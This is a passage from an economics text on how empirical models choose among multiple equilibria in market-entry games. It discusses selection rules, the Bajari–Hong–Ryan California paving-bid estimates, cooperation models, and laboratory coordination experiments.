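But best-worst randomisation can match the average number of entrants and still predict the wrong outcomes. The earlier five-firm example, where the extremes are no entry and entry by all five, also has an equilibrium in which only firms 1 and 2 enter. If that equilibrium were always played, every market would have two entrants. Best-worst randomisation with $q=0.4$ also gives an average of two, but with five entrants in 40 percent of markets and none in the rest. At those costs, it assigns zero probability to entry by firms 1 and 2 only, so the estimated profits would have to change to fit the data. The rule omits little when the extreme equilibria nearly coincide,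 as in the 2003 ACH estimates, because few other equilibria can lie between them.

A simpler option is to fix $q$ at zero. *Scenario Sampling for Large Supermodular Games* (2023) assumes that players always choose the least equilibrium when there are several. This removes a parameter that may be almost impossible to estimate, but researchers can no longer use the data to learn whether some markets reach a better equilibrium.

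The ACH rule also keeps each network in the same type of equilibrium for all 11 quarters. Among networks with two or more banks, the share in which every bank used ACH rose from 29 to 52 percent over the period. Some of these networks could have moved from a worse equilibrium to a better one. The model cannot represent such a move, so it attributes the growth to other causes, chiefly a time trend in customers' willingness to adopt. Over ten quarters, the estimated trend raises $z$ in the customer formula by 0.63, which is more than the largest possible effect of other customers' adoption (0.556).

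Finally, $q$ is the same for every network, whatever its size, wealth or banking history. Hahn and Moon propose a way to relax this assumption when the economist observes each market repeatedly. Their method assigns each market the equilibrium that best explains its record, so the choice can depend on unobserved local traits. It still assumes that a market never changes equilibrium, and it needs equilibria that are clearly different. In their simulations, with two almost identical equilibria and only five periods of data, the error in estimated profits was about five times as large as if the economist had known each market's equilibrium. With 20 periods, the two errors were almost equal.

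In the restaurant example, both firms enter with probability $0.33+0.16q$. Suppose $q$ is 0.8 in cities and 0.2 in rural areas, and revenues are the same. Both restaurants then enter in 46 percent of urban markets and 36 percent of rural ones. An economist who assumed the same $q$ everywhere would have to attribute the gap to higher revenue or lower costs in cities, and would carry that mistake into any prediction about a policy for rural areas.

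## Can data reveal a more general selection rule?

Best-worst randomisation has a single unknown probability, and it applies only when the firms agree on which equilibrium is best. More general rules work in any entry game and let the probability of selecting an equilibrium depend on its features. They developed from a simpler rule that has no parameters to estimate.

### Equal odds for every equilibrium

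*Simultaneous Equations Models for Dummy Endogenous Variables* (Bjorn and Vuong, 1984) studies whether husbands and wives take jobs. Earlier models of this kind had to assume that at least one spouse's decision did not affect the other's, because otherwise the probabilities of the possible outcomes did not sum to one. Bjorn and Vuong treated the couple as players in a game and assumed that when the game had more than one equilibrium, each was equally likely to be chosen. This made the probabilities sum to one while allowing each spouse's decision to affect the other's.

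Suppose each spouse would work only if the other did. "Both work" and "neither works" are then equilibria, and the rule gives each a probability of one half. That probability is the same whether the couple would gain a lot or almost nothing from both working, and whether or not most couples in their town both work.

The predictions from equal odds also depend on which equilibria the economist counts. In the pharmacy example, where each firm earns 0.8 alone and 0.4 beside a rival, firm 1 enters alone with probability 0.40 if the lottery covers only the two pure equilibria. Including the mixed equilibrium lowers that probability to 0.387 and raises the probability that both enter from 0.16 to 0.173. Both lotteries are symmetric between the firms, so any difference in how often the firms enter must come from their profits.

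### Odds that depend on traits

Bajari, Hong and Ryan (2010), in *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information*, let the data determine the odds. They describe each equilibrium $e$ by a list of traits $y(e)$, and give it the probability

$$\lambda(e) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \cdot y(e)\big)}{\sum_{e'} \exp\big(\beta \cdot y(e')\big)},$$

where the sum runs over all equilibria of the game. This is a logit formula, which economists also use to model how consumers choose among products. Each coefficient in $\beta$ shows how much a trait raises or lowers an equilibrium's odds. If all the coefficients are zero, every equilibrium is equally likely. With a very large coefficient on "most profitable for firm 1", the formula becomes a firm-favouring rule.

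Their application uses four traits, each either present or absent:

- The equilibrium is pure.
- It gives the players the highest total profit of any equilibrium.
- It is Pareto-dominated, meaning that some other equilibrium is better for at least one player and worse for none.
- It has the highest Nash product among the pure equilibria. With two players, this is the amount one would lose by changing its decision alone, multiplied by the amount the other would lose. A high product means that leaving the equilibrium is costly.

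The table applies these traits to two earlier examples. The pharmacies have costs of 0.5 and 0.7. Each restaurant has a cost of 0.6 and earns 0.3 if it enters alone or 0.7 if both enter.

| Equilibrium | Pure | Highest joint profit | Highest Nash product | Dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacies: firm 1 alone | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Pharmacies: firm 2 alone | yes | no | no | no |
| Pharmacies: mixed | no | no | no | yes |
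| Restaurants: both enter | yes | yes | no | no |
| Restaurants: neither enters | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Restaurants: mixed | no | no | no | yes |

We can't tell from the pharmacies whether joint profit or the Nash product matters more, because both are always higher when the firm with the lower cost is the one that enters. The Nash product is $(0.8-c_1)(c_2-0.4)$ when firm 1 is alone and $(0.8-c_2)(c_1-0.4)$ when firm 2 is, and the first exceeds the second by $0.4(c_2-c_1)$. We can tell from the restaurants, because their joint profit is higher when both enter, but their Nash product is higher when neither does. Each restaurant would lose 0.1 by deviating from "both enter" and 0.3 by deviating from "neither enters".

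### Solving and simulating the game

The method starts by finding every equilibrium, including the mixed ones. A model that allows mixing always makes a prediction, even when a game has no pure equilibrium. In the earlier game, for example, firm 1 wants to follow firm 2 and firm 2 wants to avoid firm 1, so there is no pure equilibrium. At costs of 0.6, that game has a mixed equilibrium in which each firm enters with probability one half.

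Bajari and colleagues use a free program called Gambit, which solves the equations that make randomising players indifferent and checks that nobody would gain by deviating. For a single game with five players and two choices each, this could take up to 20 minutes. Each equilibrium then gives a probability for every pattern of entry $a$. Weighting these by $\lambda$ and averaging over the payoffs $u$ that the economist does not observe gives

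$$P(a) = \int \Big[\sum_{e \in E(u)} \lambda(e)\,\Pr(a \mid e)\Big]\, h(u \mid \theta)\, du,$$

where $E(u)$ is the set of equilibria, $\theta$ contains the payoff parameters and $h$ is the distribution of payoffs they imply.

A search for the best parameters tries thousands of values of $\theta$, and solving new games for each would take far too long. Bajari and colleagues avoid this with importance sampling. They draw $S$ sets of payoffs from a fixed distribution $q$, solve those games once, and change only the weights:

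$$\hat P(a) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\Big[\sum_{e \in E(u_s)} \lambda(e)\,\Pr(a \mid e)\Big]\frac{h(u_s \mid \theta)}{q(u_s)}.$$

If a set of payoffs is twice as likely under the new parameters as under $q$, it gets double weight. The equilibria in $E(u_s)$ stay the same throughout the search. The estimates are the values of $\theta$ and $\beta$ that bring the predicted probabilities closest to the observed entry patterns.

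The shortcut works badly if $q$ is far from the truth, because a few draws then carry nearly all the weight. Bajari and colleagues choose $q$ by first estimating a simpler model in which each firm's unobserved profits are private information. They then repeat the estimation from the updated values until the results settle.

### What could separate selection from profits?

Entry patterns alone do not contain enough information to reveal a more general selection rule. With two firms there are four possible outcomes, but only three independent probabilities because the four must sum to one. Each firm has one average profit from entering alone and another from entering beside its rival, so there are four unknowns even if the selection rule is known. With four firms, there are 32 average profits and 15 independent probabilities.

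One solution is to find markets where a rival's decision is nearly certain. Suppose firm 1's costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and firm 2 is so far from some towns that it almost never enters them. Firm 1 then decides as if it had no rival, so if it enters 80 percent of these towns, it must earn 0.8 alone. If it enters 40 percent of the towns where firm 2 is almost sure to be present, it must earn 0.4 beside a rival. The same comparison for firm 2 gives its payoffs.

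The economist can then choose between the two explanations for the earlier sample of 1,000 markets. With these payoffs, firm 1 must have won about 81 percent of the disputed markets. If firm 1 had instead entered 87 percent of the towns that firm 2 avoids, and firm 2 had entered 70 percent of the towns that firm 1 avoids, the economist would have concluded that the firms had unequal profits and were equally likely to win a disputed market.

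Few datasets contain enough such markets, and the markets themselves may be unusual, since a town that one chain never considers probably differs from a town that both want. Bajari and colleagues also have to assume that the selection rule depends only on relative payoffs, so multiplying every payoff by ten would not change the odds of each equilibrium being selected. This excludes a rule under which firms coordinate only when a lot of money is at stake.

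Another solution is to use variables that shift one firm's profit and no other's, such as each contractor's distance from a building site. Suppose each of two firms can be at any of five distances. The 25 combinations of distances give 75 independent probabilities but only 20 average profits to estimate, which leaves information for estimating the selection rule. Having more probabilities than unknowns is necessary for a unique answer but does not guarantee one.

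The argument requires that these variables affect selection only through payoffs. It would fail if contractors had an understanding that the nearest one bids, because distance would then determine the equilibrium directly. Bajari and colleagues acknowledge that firms wary of antitrust investigators might well prefer a rule based on something easy to communicate.

An earlier draft of Bajari, Hong and Ryan's *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Games of Complete Information* (2004) also proposed using variables that affect selection but not payoffs. They suggested, for example, that the New York attorney general's 2001 criticism of stock analysts for making too many "buy" recommendations moved analysts to an equilibrium with more "sell" recommendations. But an investigation also makes a misleading "buy" recommendation riskier, which changes payoffs. Past behaviour has a similar weakness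 as a selection variable, since a firm that entered last year may have lower costs this year.

Even with known payoffs, no dataset could reveal a separate probability for every equilibrium in a large game. With four players and two choices each, the number of equilibria has an approximate upper limit of 2,401, while data on outcomes provide only 15 independent probabilities. Most games have far fewer equilibria than the limit, but the gap explains why the selection rule has to rely on a few traits of the equilibria.

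In practice, the selection rule is also harder to estimate than profits. Bajari and colleagues simulated a two-firm entry game in which the selection rule's true coefficient on mixed equilibria was 1, so firms played the mixed equilibrium 58 percent of the time when there were three equilibria. The average estimate of this coefficient was 0.14 with 100 markets, with a standard deviation of 2.3, and 0.73 with 400 markets, with a standard deviation of 0.38. But the estimated effect of a competitor on profits averaged very close to its true value with only 25 markets.

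Firms reveal a mixed equilibrium only when they seem to make a mistake, because both enter or neither enters a market that is profitable for exactly one. These cases are a small part of the data. The simulation also favoured the method, because $q$ was chosen using the true parameters.

### Bidding for highway work in California

Bajari and colleagues applied the method to 414 paving contracts that California's transport department awarded in 1999 and 2000. The winning bids totalled $1.3 billion, and 271 firms submitted 1,938 bids. In the model, the four largest firms decide simultaneously whether to bid, and the other firms' decisions are taken as given. Simultaneous decisions are a reasonable assumption because antitrust law forbids bidders to discuss their plans.

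This setting has an advantage over most entry studies because the bids contain information about profits. Bajari and colleagues used an established method to infer each bidder's costs from its bid and the competition it faced, and from this estimated what each large firm would expect to earn against every possible combination of the other three. They then needed the entry decisions only to estimate the cost of preparing a bid, the scale of profits and the selection rule.

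The table shows the selection estimates. The last column converts each coefficient into the odds of selecting an equilibrium with the trait over an otherwise identical one without it.

| Trait | Coefficient | Standard deviation | 95% interval | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | −1.35 | 0.80 | −2.49 to 0.20 | 0.26 to 1 |
| Highest joint profit | 6.44 | 0.53 | 5.62 to 7.51 | 624 to 1 |
| Pareto-dominated | −5.38 | 0.70 | −6.72 to −4.10 | 0.005 to 1 |
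| Highest Nash product | 4.41 | 1.10 | 2.97 to 6.48 | 83 to 1 |

The estimated costs of preparing a bid look plausible. They range from about $23,000 for Granite Construction to $235,000 for M. C. M. Construction. For each of the four firms, the estimated cost is between 0.5 and 1.4 percent of the average contract it won, close to the industry estimate of one percent that Bajari and colleagues cite.

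There are two more reasons to doubt the precision of the selection estimates. Their standard deviations ignore the uncertainty in the first-step profit estimates. There are also few auctions in which two of the four large firms competed, which would be the most direct evidence that they had failed to avoid each other. Granite bid 244 times, but the other three bid only 67 times between them, so there were at most 67 such auctions.

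Joint profit has by far the largest effect. Bajari and colleagues interpret this as tacit collusion, in which firms coordinate without an explicit agreement. A convention that the nearest contractor bids could produce a similar result, because the nearest firm usually has the lowest transport costs and so adds most to joint profit. Distance is also one of the main reasons the firms' profits differ in this study, so a preference for joint profit would be hard to distinguish from such a convention in the data.

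### Did the bidders favour mixed equilibria?

Bajari and colleagues report that mixed equilibria are more likely than pure ones and that firms avoid dominated equilibria. These findings seem to conflict, because mixed equilibria in entry games are often dominated, as they are for the pharmacies.

Each coefficient measures the effect of one trait when the others are held fixed, so the coefficients don't contradict each other. The estimate of −1.35 implies that a mixed equilibrium is about four times as likely to be selected as a pure one with the same joint-profit, dominance and Nash-product traits. But if the mixed equilibrium is dominated and the pure one is not, the pure one is about 56 times as likely to be selected.

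The comparison also leaves out the pure equilibrium with the highest Nash product. Only pure equilibria can have this trait, and at least one does in any game that has a pure equilibrium. Adding the two coefficients gives 4.41 − 1.35 = 3.06, which makes that equilibrium about 21 times as likely as a mixed one that is otherwise the same. Mixed equilibria are therefore estimated to be more likely only than the remaining pure ones, and even that difference is uncertain because the interval includes zero.

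To illustrate, we apply the California coefficients to the pharmacies with costs of 0.5 and 0.7. The scores are 9.50 for "firm 1 alone", −1.35 for "firm 2 alone" and −5.38 for the mixed equilibrium, so "firm 1 alone" has a probability of more than 99.99 percent. The estimated rule is therefore close to always picking the highest joint profit, at least when joint profit and the Nash product favour the same equilibrium. When they favour different pure equilibria and neither is dominated, the odds are only about 8 to 1 for the one with the higher joint profit.

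Bajari and colleagues' explanations are also hard to reconcile. They argue that bidders randomise because they cannot coordinate on who should bid, citing laboratory evidence, but also that bidders tacitly coordinate on the most profitable equilibrium. Both could be true in different auctions, but this rule uses the same coefficients for all of them. Alternatively, errors in the estimated profits may make some sensible bids look like mistakes, which are then modelled as randomising.

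The 2004 draft shows why the total probability of mixed equilibria can mislead. It uses data on 261 golf courses in 124 local markets in North and South Carolina to study whether courses set up websites. The coefficient on mixed equilibria was only 0.20, so each mixed equilibrium was 1.2 times as likely as a similar pure one. The total probability of mixed equilibria was still 70 percent, because the logit formula gives every equilibrium some probability and many were mixed. Some games with five courses had more than 30 equilibria, most of them at least partly mixed.

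The golf study also reports that efficient equilibria were more likely, but its printed formula implies the opposite. The formula multiplies a positive coefficient, 0.58, by an equilibrium's shortfall from the highest joint payoff, so a larger shortfall would make an equilibrium more likely. The discrepancy could be a misprint, but it makes the result weak support for the California finding.

### What a trait-based rule predicts

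A trait-based rule can favour a different equilibrium when costs change. Suppose a subsidy reduces firm 2's cost from 0.7 to 0.45 and leaves firm 1's at 0.5. Either firm could still be the only entrant. Under a rule that favours firm 1, or a coin toss between the two pure equilibria, the subsidy has no predicted effect. Under the trait-based rule with the California coefficients, firm 2 almost certainly replaces firm 1.

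This response may be too sharp. The trait records only which equilibrium has the highest joint profit, not by how much, so a subsidy that made firm 2 cheaper by one dollar would have the same effect. A rule based on the size of the profit gap would respond more gradually, but it would conflict with the assumption that only relative payoffs matter. Bajari and colleagues do not simulate a policy for the California bidders, so their study doesn't show how much the choice of rule would matter there.

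### Cooperation instead of equilibrium

All these rules assume that the firms play some equilibrium. Two earlier studies of couples tested alternatives. *Games in Econometrics with Applications to Labor Economics* (Bjorn, 1986) compared the simultaneous game with versions in which the husband or the wife decides first. *Estimation of Econometric Models of Some Discrete Games* (Kooreman, 1994) used Dutch data and added models in which couples reach a Pareto-optimal outcome, where neither spouse could do better without the other doing worse. Each model assumes that every couple behaves in the same way.

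*Estimation and inference in discrete games with uncertain behavior* (Aradillas-Lopez, 2025) allows behaviour to differ between markets. The study covers the home-improvement chains Lowe's and Home Depot in 954 American markets in 2022. In some markets the chains play a pure equilibrium, and in others they cooperate by choosing the outcome with the highest total profit, whether or not it is an equilibrium.

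If both pharmacies have costs of 0.3, the only equilibrium is for both to enter, with a total profit of 0.2. If they cooperated, only one would enter and they would share 0.5. The firm left out could make 0.1 by entering, so this outcome is not an equilibrium and no selection rule could choose it. The joint-profit trait in the California study compares only equilibria, so it excludes this outcome.

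Like Bresnahan and Reiss, Aradillas-Lopez models only the number of chains in each market, so the application needs no rule for which chain enters. If $\pi(z)$ is the probability of cooperation in a market of size $z$, the expected number of chains is

$$\pi(z)\,N_C(x) + \big(1-\pi(z)\big)\,N_E(x),$$

where $N_C$ and $N_E$ are the expected numbers under cooperation and equilibrium, given the market's characteristics $x$. Both kinds of behaviour leave a market empty in exactly the same cases, when neither chain could make money there alone. Empty markets therefore help to estimate profits without competition. The number of chains elsewhere then helps to estimate the effect of competition and the probability of cooperation.

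The average estimated probability of cooperation is 0.45, and it falls as markets get larger. Home Depot's presence reduces Lowe's profit by 0.95 standard deviations of unobserved profit (standard error 0.14), while the presence of Lowe's reduces Home Depot's profit by 0.26 (0.02). The cooperation estimate is less certain than these standard errors might suggest. In simulations with 1,000 markets and a true cooperation probability of one third, a quarter of the estimates were below 0.18 and a quarter were above 0.50.

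The pattern across market sizes could also arise if a rival reduces profit more in small towns. Fewer small towns would then have both chains, which could look like cooperation because the model assumes that a rival reduces profit by the same amount in every market. The method also requires that, among markets of the same size, the probability of cooperation does not vary with other influences on profit, such as income or distance from a warehouse.

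Aradillas-Lopez also sets out a fuller model with separate probabilities for whether the firms cooperate and for which equilibrium they play if they don't. A subsidy that cut both pharmacies' costs from 0.5 to 0.3, for example, would bring in a second firm where they play an equilibrium but not where they cooperate. If they cooperate in 45 percent of such markets, the subsidy would add an average of 0.55 firms per market, while a model that assumed equilibrium everywhere would predict one more firm per market.

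## Do players reach the Pareto-best equilibrium when their choices can be watched?

Researchers often cannot separate the selection rule from the firms' profits in market data, but in an experiment they set the payoffs themselves, so they can see directly from the players' choices which equilibrium is reached. Experiments also highlight how much a player loses if it enters alone, which most of the earlier rules ignore.

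### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Suppose the two restaurants from the earlier example each have a cost of 0.6. Each makes 0.1 if both enter, loses 0.3 if it enters alone, and makes nothing if it stays out. In 1988, the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing between equilibria such as "both enter" and "both stay out". Under one, an equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every player earns more in it than in any other equilibrium, so "both enter" is payoff-dominant as well as Pareto-best.

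Risk dominance depends on how confident each player must be about the other. If a restaurant believes that its rival will enter with probability $p$, it expects to make

$$0.1p - 0.3(1-p),$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.75. A restaurant with no idea what its rival will do, and which therefore puts $p$ at one half, expects to lose 0.1 by entering. "Neither enters" is therefore risk-dominant.

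When the two criteria conflict, Harsanyi and Selten's theory gives priority to payoff dominance, as Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, points out. But risk dominance can also serve as a selection rule, and it has no parameters to estimate. In a game like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the higher Nash product, a trait that also appeared in the California bidding study. For restaurants with costs $c_1$ and $c_2$ between 0.3 and 0.7, "both enter" is risk-dominant if

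$$(0.7-c_1)(0.7-c_2) > (c_1-0.3)(c_2-0.3),$$

which simplifies to $c_1+c_2<1$. Half of the region of multiplicity meets this condition, so the expected number of entrants is 1.00, midway between the Pareto-worst figure of 0.84 and the Pareto-best figure of 1.16.

The selection rule also changes predictions about subsidies. If each restaurant's cost is 0.52, both stay out under risk dominance, but any subsidy to them worth more than 0.04 in total brings both in. Under the Pareto-worst rule, the subsidy must make one restaurant willing to enter alone, which takes more than 0.22. Under the Pareto-best rule, both enter without a subsidy.

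### How a little private information can select an equilibrium

There is also a theoretical argument that rational players will follow risk dominance. In van Damme and Carlsson (1993), *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, each player sees the payoffs with a small private error, a setup called a global game. When there are two players with two choices each, only the risk-dominant equilibrium remains as the error shrinks towards zero.

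We can illustrate the argument with the restaurants by adapting an investment game from Yildiz's lecture notes, *Global Games*. Suppose both restaurants have the same cost, which could be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each has its own very accurate estimate of it.

1. A restaurant enters if its estimate is below 0.3, whatever it expects the other to do.
2. A restaurant with an estimate of exactly 0.3 knows that the other's estimate is as likely to be lower as higher. The other will therefore enter with probability at least one half, which makes expected revenue at least 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5. The restaurant enters, and so does one with a slightly higher estimate.
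3. Restaurants are now sure to enter up to a somewhat higher estimate, and the same reasoning applies there. It keeps raising the limit until it reaches 0.5.

The argument also works downwards from 0.7, above which a restaurant never enters. It too stops at 0.5, so each restaurant enters if its estimate is below 0.5 and stays out if it is above. At a true cost of 0.6, neither enters, even though both know they would make money if both entered, because each is unsure of the other's estimate and of what the other believes about its own estimate.

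Private information does not always have this effect. Suppose each restaurant's cost is an independent draw between 0.55 and 0.65 that only it can see. "Always enter" and "never enter" both remain equilibria, because no cost in that range is low enough to make a restaurant enter alone or high enough to keep it out when its rival enters. The global-game argument requires some chance of such extreme costs. An economist who relies on it must therefore defend an assumption about what firms know, and entry data alone provide little evidence about that.

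### What pairs of players do

Experimenters have often studied games like the restaurants', which they call "stag hunts". *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled data from eight such experiments, with 970 people in 90 sessions. The players changed partners between rounds and could not communicate beforehand.

The table covers the games in which a player who stays out gets the same payoff whatever the other player does, as with the restaurants. The payoffs are rescaled so that each player gets 0.1 if both enter.

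| Loss from entering alone | Probability of rival's entry needed | People | Entered in round 1 | Entered in round 8 | Range across sessions, round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 10 | 90% | 100% | one session |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 90 | 69% | 90% | 70–100% |
| 0.22 | 0.69 | 90 | 73% | 53% | 36–69% |
| 0.30 | 0.75 | 110 | 60% | 56% | 0–100% |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 80 | 41% | 13% | 0–50% |

The fourth row is the restaurants' game. More than half of the players chose to enter, although staying out was risk-dominant. By round 8, everyone entered in at least one session and nobody entered in another. Learning could produce this split if players respond to how often others have entered, since entry should then spread in a group where more than 75 percent enter and die out in a group where fewer do.

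This looks like best-worst randomisation, but the share of players entering falls sharply as entering alone becomes more costly. A single probability for all markets, like the 39 percent estimated for bank networks, would not capture this drop if the risk of entering alone varies between markets.

Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance is enough to predict behaviour. A better predictor is how likely the other player can be to stay out before entering stops being worthwhile. For the restaurants, this maximum probability is 0.25. Even this measure leaves a lot unexplained. In a new experiment, people played 16 such games at once. When the maximum probability was in the middle of its range, they took the risky action less often than people in the earlier studies. Paying them in a way designed to make them indifferent to risk had no effect, so ordinary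 risk aversion does not seem to explain their caution.

### Why large groups usually fail

Coordination is much harder when one reluctant player can spoil the outcome for everyone. In the best-known experiment, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort from 1 to 7. In dollars, each student earned

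$$0.60 + 0.20 \times (\text{lowest effort in the group}) - 0.10 \times (\text{own effort}).$$

Each student earns $1.30 if all choose effort 7 and $0.70 if all choose effort 1. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and the highest is Pareto-best. But a student who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 earns $0.10.

Suppose the only choices were 1 and 7. Then 7 would be the better choice if the chance that everyone else chose it was above one half. A single partner would have to choose 7 with a probability of more than 50 percent, while 15 others deciding independently would each have to choose it with a probability of more than about 95.5 percent.

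Crawford reports that the large groups reached the worst equilibrium, with 72 percent of students choosing the lowest effort within ten rounds. When the experimenters made effort free, 96 percent were choosing the highest effort by the fifth round, so the students evidently understood the game. But when the experimenters restored the original payoffs, 84 percent fell to the lowest effort within five rounds.

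The same payoffs gave very different results in pairs. When partners stayed together, 90 percent of students reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, their choices showed no clear trend. A student with a permanent partner can choose a high effort now to encourage the partner to do the same later.

*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) collected results from several experiments of this kind. The table shows each group's lowest effort in the fifth round.

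| Group size | Groups | Lowest effort was 7 | Lowest effort was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

Group size is not the only cause. Van Huyck and colleagues also ran games with groups of nine in which each player did best by staying close to the group's median effort, and earned more if that median was high. One cautious player had little influence on the median, and Crawford notes that the groups settled at whatever median they started with. Most entry games probably lie between these cases. For example, a bank considering electronic payments needs some other banks to adopt, but not all.

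Communication helps small groups, but according to Weber, large ones still struggle even when they can talk. Large groups do better if they grow slowly. In Weber's experiment, some groups grew from two players to 12, adding newcomers who had seen all the earlier results. Several of these groups coordinated above the lowest effort, some of them at the highest. No group did so if it started with 12 players or if its newcomers had not seen the earlier results.

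Relationships matter too. Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2022), in *Measuring “Group Cohesion” to Reveal the Power of Social Relationships*, found that close-knit groups were very likely to reach the better equilibria in games of this type. Members' expectations of one another seem to be the main reason, more than their concern for one another's earnings.

### Competing players fill the market, but which ones?

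When entrants compete, the players usually disagree about which equilibrium is best, so experiments test something else: whether the right number enter and whether anyone can predict who they will be. In Duffy and Hopkins (2004), *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, groups of six students played the same entry game for 100 rounds. Staying out paid $8, and entering paid

$$8 + 2(2.1 - m)$$

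dollars, where $m$ was the number of entrants. Two entrants thus earned $8.20 each, but three earned only $6.20. Every pure equilibrium has exactly two entrants, and any of the 15 possible pairs could be the ones to enter. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each student enters with probability 0.22, giving an average of 1.32 entrants.

Over the last 50 rounds, the average number of entrants was between 1.54 and 2.40 in all nine sessions, but who entered varied by session. In three sessions, the students could see each individual's choices. Players 3 and 6 ended up as the permanent entrants in one of these, and players 2 and 5 in another. In the third, one player always entered while two others were still competing for the second place at the end. All six students faced the same payoffs, so payoffs could not have predicted which of them would enter.

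The groups also took a long time to settle. The first of these three reached its final equilibrium in round 54 and the second in round 85. In the other six sessions, where students saw only their own payoffs or the total number of entrants, no group had fully split into permanent entrants and non-entrants by the last ten rounds. The learning models that Duffy and Hopkins tested predicted that seeing individual choices would make no difference. An earlier experiment, *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games*, also found large differences between individuals that did not shrink with practice.

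These results support Bresnahan and Reiss's decision to model the number of entrants instead of their identities. But they also suggest caution about young markets. Before a group settled, too many or too few students often entered, much as if they were randomising. An economist who saw only those rounds could mistake learning for a mixed equilibrium. This is another reason to doubt the mixed equilibria estimated for the California bidders.

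### Can learning show which equilibrium firms will reach?

If firms adjust to one another step by step, an economist could simulate the adjustment to see where it ends instead of assuming a selection rule directly. Lee and Pakes (2009), in *Multiple Equilibria and Selection by Learning in an Applied Setting*, tried this for cash machines in Pittsfield, Massachusetts. They used existing estimates of bank profits to simulate a merger that left seven banks, together with an unexpected change in the cost of running a machine.

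There were 170,544 ways to allocate up to 15 machines among the banks, but never more than three were equilibria. With an average cost increase of $20,000 per machine, two equilibria had ten machines and one had 12. Lee and Pakes started each simulation from the 14 machines in place after the merger and compared two ways of learning:

| Equilibrium reached | Banks respond to rivals' latest choices | Banks respond to rivals' whole record |
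|---|---|---|
| Ten machines, largest bank has four | 82–89% | 41–47% |
| Ten machines, largest bank has five | 10–13% | 30–44% |
| Twelve machines | 1–6% | 15–29% |

The ranges cover three levels of random variation in costs. Simulating the adjustment therefore replaces an assumption about selection with one about learning, and the choice of learning model matters a lot. In this market, though, no bank's number of machines differed by more than one across the equilibria. Lee and Pakes attribute this similarity to the differences between the banks. If the banks had been identical, swapping their roles in one of the ten-machine equilibria would have given 210 equilibria.

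These are simulations, so they don't show how real banks learn. *Just starting out* (Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes, 2017) follows real firms in a new British market. From November 2005, power stations could set their own monthly prices for frequency response, the rapid changes in output that keep the electricity grid stable. The average price rose from £3.1 to £7.2 per megawatt hour by early 2007, fell to £4.8 by May 2009, and then stayed between £4.3 and £5.1 until the study ended in October 2011.

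While prices were falling, a model in which firms responded to rivals' latest bids missed the average price by £0.33, compared with £0.53 for an equilibrium model. Once prices had settled, the errors were £0.15 and £0.17 respectively. The small errors in the later period are weaker evidence for the models than they seem, because the study estimated firms' costs by assuming that their bids in that period were, on average, the most profitable.

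This is good evidence that firms can reach an equilibrium by learning, but it took them about three and a half years of monthly bidding. It doesn't show which equilibrium firms select when there are several, because Doraszelski and colleagues searched for multiple equilibria and never found more than one. The firms were also setting prices, which are much easier to reverse than a decision to build a store.

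### From students to firms

Coordination becomes harder as the loss from entering alone grows and as success depends on more players. This is the experimental finding most likely to carry over to firms, because they face the same incentives. A selection rule for complementary entry should therefore let the probability of the Pareto-best equilibrium vary with both factors. The percentages from the experiments are much less likely to carry over, since they changed between experiments even when the payoffs were equivalent.

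Firms can also avoid the problem in ways that most of these experiments rule out. If one restaurant opens first, the other can see it and will make 0.1 by following. The first can therefore enter safely if it is confident about the second's costs, and both end up in the market. A landlord could get the same result by offering two leases that take effect only if both restaurants sign. Laboratory results from simultaneous choices may therefore overstate how often real firms end up in the worse equilibrium.

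Other differences make coordination harder for firms. A student who enters alone loses a small sum and can choose again a minute later, while a restaurant may lose its whole investment. Few firms get close to 100 attempts at the same decision, so many markets in a dataset may still be far from settling on an equilibrium.

Firms may also carry habits from one market to another. In *Coordination and Cooperation*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025) found that people who chose the risky but efficient action in a stag hunt were also more likely to cooperate in repeated games. If managers are also consistent, a chain could be about as willing to take the risk in one market as in another. A model that draws the equilibrium separately in each market would miss this link between markets.

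Which competing firms enter a market may be easier to predict than these experiments suggest. The experiments gave no student an advantage over the others, whereas an airline with a hub at one end of a route may be the obvious entrant even when a rival could also serve the route profitably. So market data are needed to test whether rivals actually give way to such a firm.

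## What does a wrong rule do to estimated profits, and what can be learned without one?

In the laboratory entry games, some students ended up always entering, although everyone faced the same payoffs. If firms behave the same way, an economist who sees only which firms entered may wrongly conclude that the regular entrant is more profitable. The example of two competing pharmacies shows how large this mistake can be.

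### The bias from assuming a fair coin

As before, the two identical firms each earn revenue of 0.8 alone and 0.4 beside a rival, and their entry costs are uniformly distributed. But firm 1 now wins every disputed market, perhaps because firm 2 expects it to. In a large sample, both firms would enter 16 percent of markets, neither would enter 4 percent, firm 1 alone would enter 48 percent, and firm 2 alone would enter 32 percent.

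An analyst who knows the distribution of costs wants to estimate the revenues. The analyst assumes that a fair coin settles disputed markets and that a rival reduces either firm's revenue by the same amount, $d$. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the firms' revenues when alone, the data give three equations:

$$(a_1-d)(a_2-d)=0.16,$$

$$(1-a_1)(1-a_2)=0.04,$$

$$(a_1-a_2)(1+d)=0.48-0.32=0.16.$$

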